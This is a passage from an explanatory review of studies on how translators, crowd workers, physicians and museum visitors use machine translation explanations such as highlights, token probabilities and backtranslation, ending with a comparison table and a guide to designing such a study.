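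Participants rated the highlights' usefulness at 3.8 and 4.2 out of 5 in the first study and 3.9 in the second. Some noticed many false alarms, and some worried that they would overlook errors outside the highlights. Ratings were consistent with performance in these studies, unlike in the study of professional editors. The crowd workers had less experience checking translations than the editors, and the highlights gave them a comparison they would otherwise have had to make themselves.

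### Showing translators the model's internal values

Few studies have shown translators the attention weights and attribution scores that researchers use. *Exploring NMT Explainability for Translators Using NMT Visualising Tools* (Gonzalez-Saez, Nakhlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a focus group of six translators, run by the MAKE-NMTViz project, that did. The translators examined Chinese, French or Spanish translations of ten English sentences that machine translation often gets wrong. They could see how the model had split the words into tokens, its attention weights, a heatmap of input × gradient scores, the most probable tokens at each step, and the partial translations that beam search had considered.

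Three of the translators, one for each language pair, then rated how meaningful each display was, and specialists in machine translation rated how accurate it was. The specialists considered attention the most accurate display, but the translators found it among the least meaningful and especially hard to interpret for long sentences. The translators preferred the probable tokens and the beam search, which they also considered the most useful for their work. For "requested", for example, the French display offered "demander", "exiger", "réclamer" and other verbs.

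Although these displays show alternatives rather than reasons, a translator working on the doctor's sentence might find them more useful than an attention grid. If she sees "La" at 0.70 and "El" at 0.25, she can tell that the model gave both genders substantial probability and that she should check the gender.

Some of the probabilities were hard to use because words were split into tokens. The Spanish "solicité" appeared as "so", "licit" and "é", each with its own probability, but the translators wanted one probability for the whole word. A display could calculate this by multiplying the three, so 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95 would give 0.43.

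Three raters are too few to establish what translators in general understand, and the accuracy ratings were the specialists' opinions, not the results of tests on the models. But the mismatch is a warning to developers, because the translators could hardly use the display that the specialists trusted most.

### Readers who cannot check the translation

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* describes an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors read an English translation of a message from a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something, then chose which of two photographs matched her message. In one case, a message about stepping on letters became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct photograph showed characters on a floor, but the mistranslation suggested the other one, which showed notes stuck to a wall.

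Such errors misled visitors with little or no Spanish but not those who knew it well. Visitors without any Spanish missed even errors that made the English sound wrong. They relied on bad translations mostly because they had no way to assess them and no alternative, not because they were sure the translations were right. After losing points because of a misleading error, visitors tried to compare the two texts more often, but this did not help those who knew little Spanish.

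The experiment tested no explanations, so it serves as a baseline. It suggests that telling these readers to be careful would achieve little. They need something they can compare in a language they know, or a way to get help. Ki and colleagues point out that backtranslation doesn't provide this comparison, because it turns the translation back into the source language, which these readers can't understand.

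The table compares the findings by audience.

| Audience | What helped | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Know the source language but not the target language | Question tables and backtranslation (Ki and colleagues) | Highlights on a text they could not read |
| Physicians | Backtranslation, for critical errors (Mehandru and colleagues) | Quality scores, which were less effective for such errors |
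| Know some of the source language | Transcriptions, in one small group (Han and colleagues) | Error spans, which led to unnecessary requests |
| Bilingual crowd workers | Highlights that pair phrases (Briakou and colleagues) | The same highlights, for invented phrases that were easy to spot |
| Professional post-editors | Highlights from any source, for planted errors (Sarti and colleagues) | Highlights as a way to work faster |
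| Translators looking inside a model | Probabilities and alternatives (Gonzalez-Saez and colleagues) | Attention weights |
| Know little or nothing of the source language | No clear benefit from the help tested | Transcriptions and error spans, for people with basic French |

The studies used different tasks and kinds of error, so the table can't show which kind of help is best overall. It does show that how well error highlights work depends on which languages the reader knows. People who could read both the original and the translation benefited somewhat from them, but people who couldn't read the translation found them more tiring and less useful than the other kinds of help.

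### Designing a study

Suppose a developer wants to know whether translators can use the explanation "The model uses the pronoun to choose the doctor's gender". She could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one audience and one decision with a known right answer. Here, translators could decide whether to ask the client about a person's gender.
2. Confirm first that the explanation is accurate. Otherwise, translators who understand it perfectly will make wrong predictions.
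3. Use translations that the system really produced, including correct ones and mistakes of its own.
4. Assign people at random to three groups: no explanation, the real explanation, and a sham explanation of the same length that names an irrelevant word. If the sham helps just as much, the benefit does not come from the content.
5. Ask for a decision before and after the explanation, and count the changes from correct to wrong separately. Give unnecessary checks a cost, so that people can't succeed by checking everything.
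6. Ask people to predict the model's output for new sentences, and collect ratings last.
7. Before starting, choose the main measure and any subgroups, and work out how many people the study needs.

The last step would have changed several of the studies described here. A study needs about 1,370 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 65% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is 86 people per group if each makes 16 decisions. Detecting a rise from 65% to 80% takes only about 135 decisions per group, or nine people. Both studies would need more people if each person's decisions resemble each other, as they usually do.
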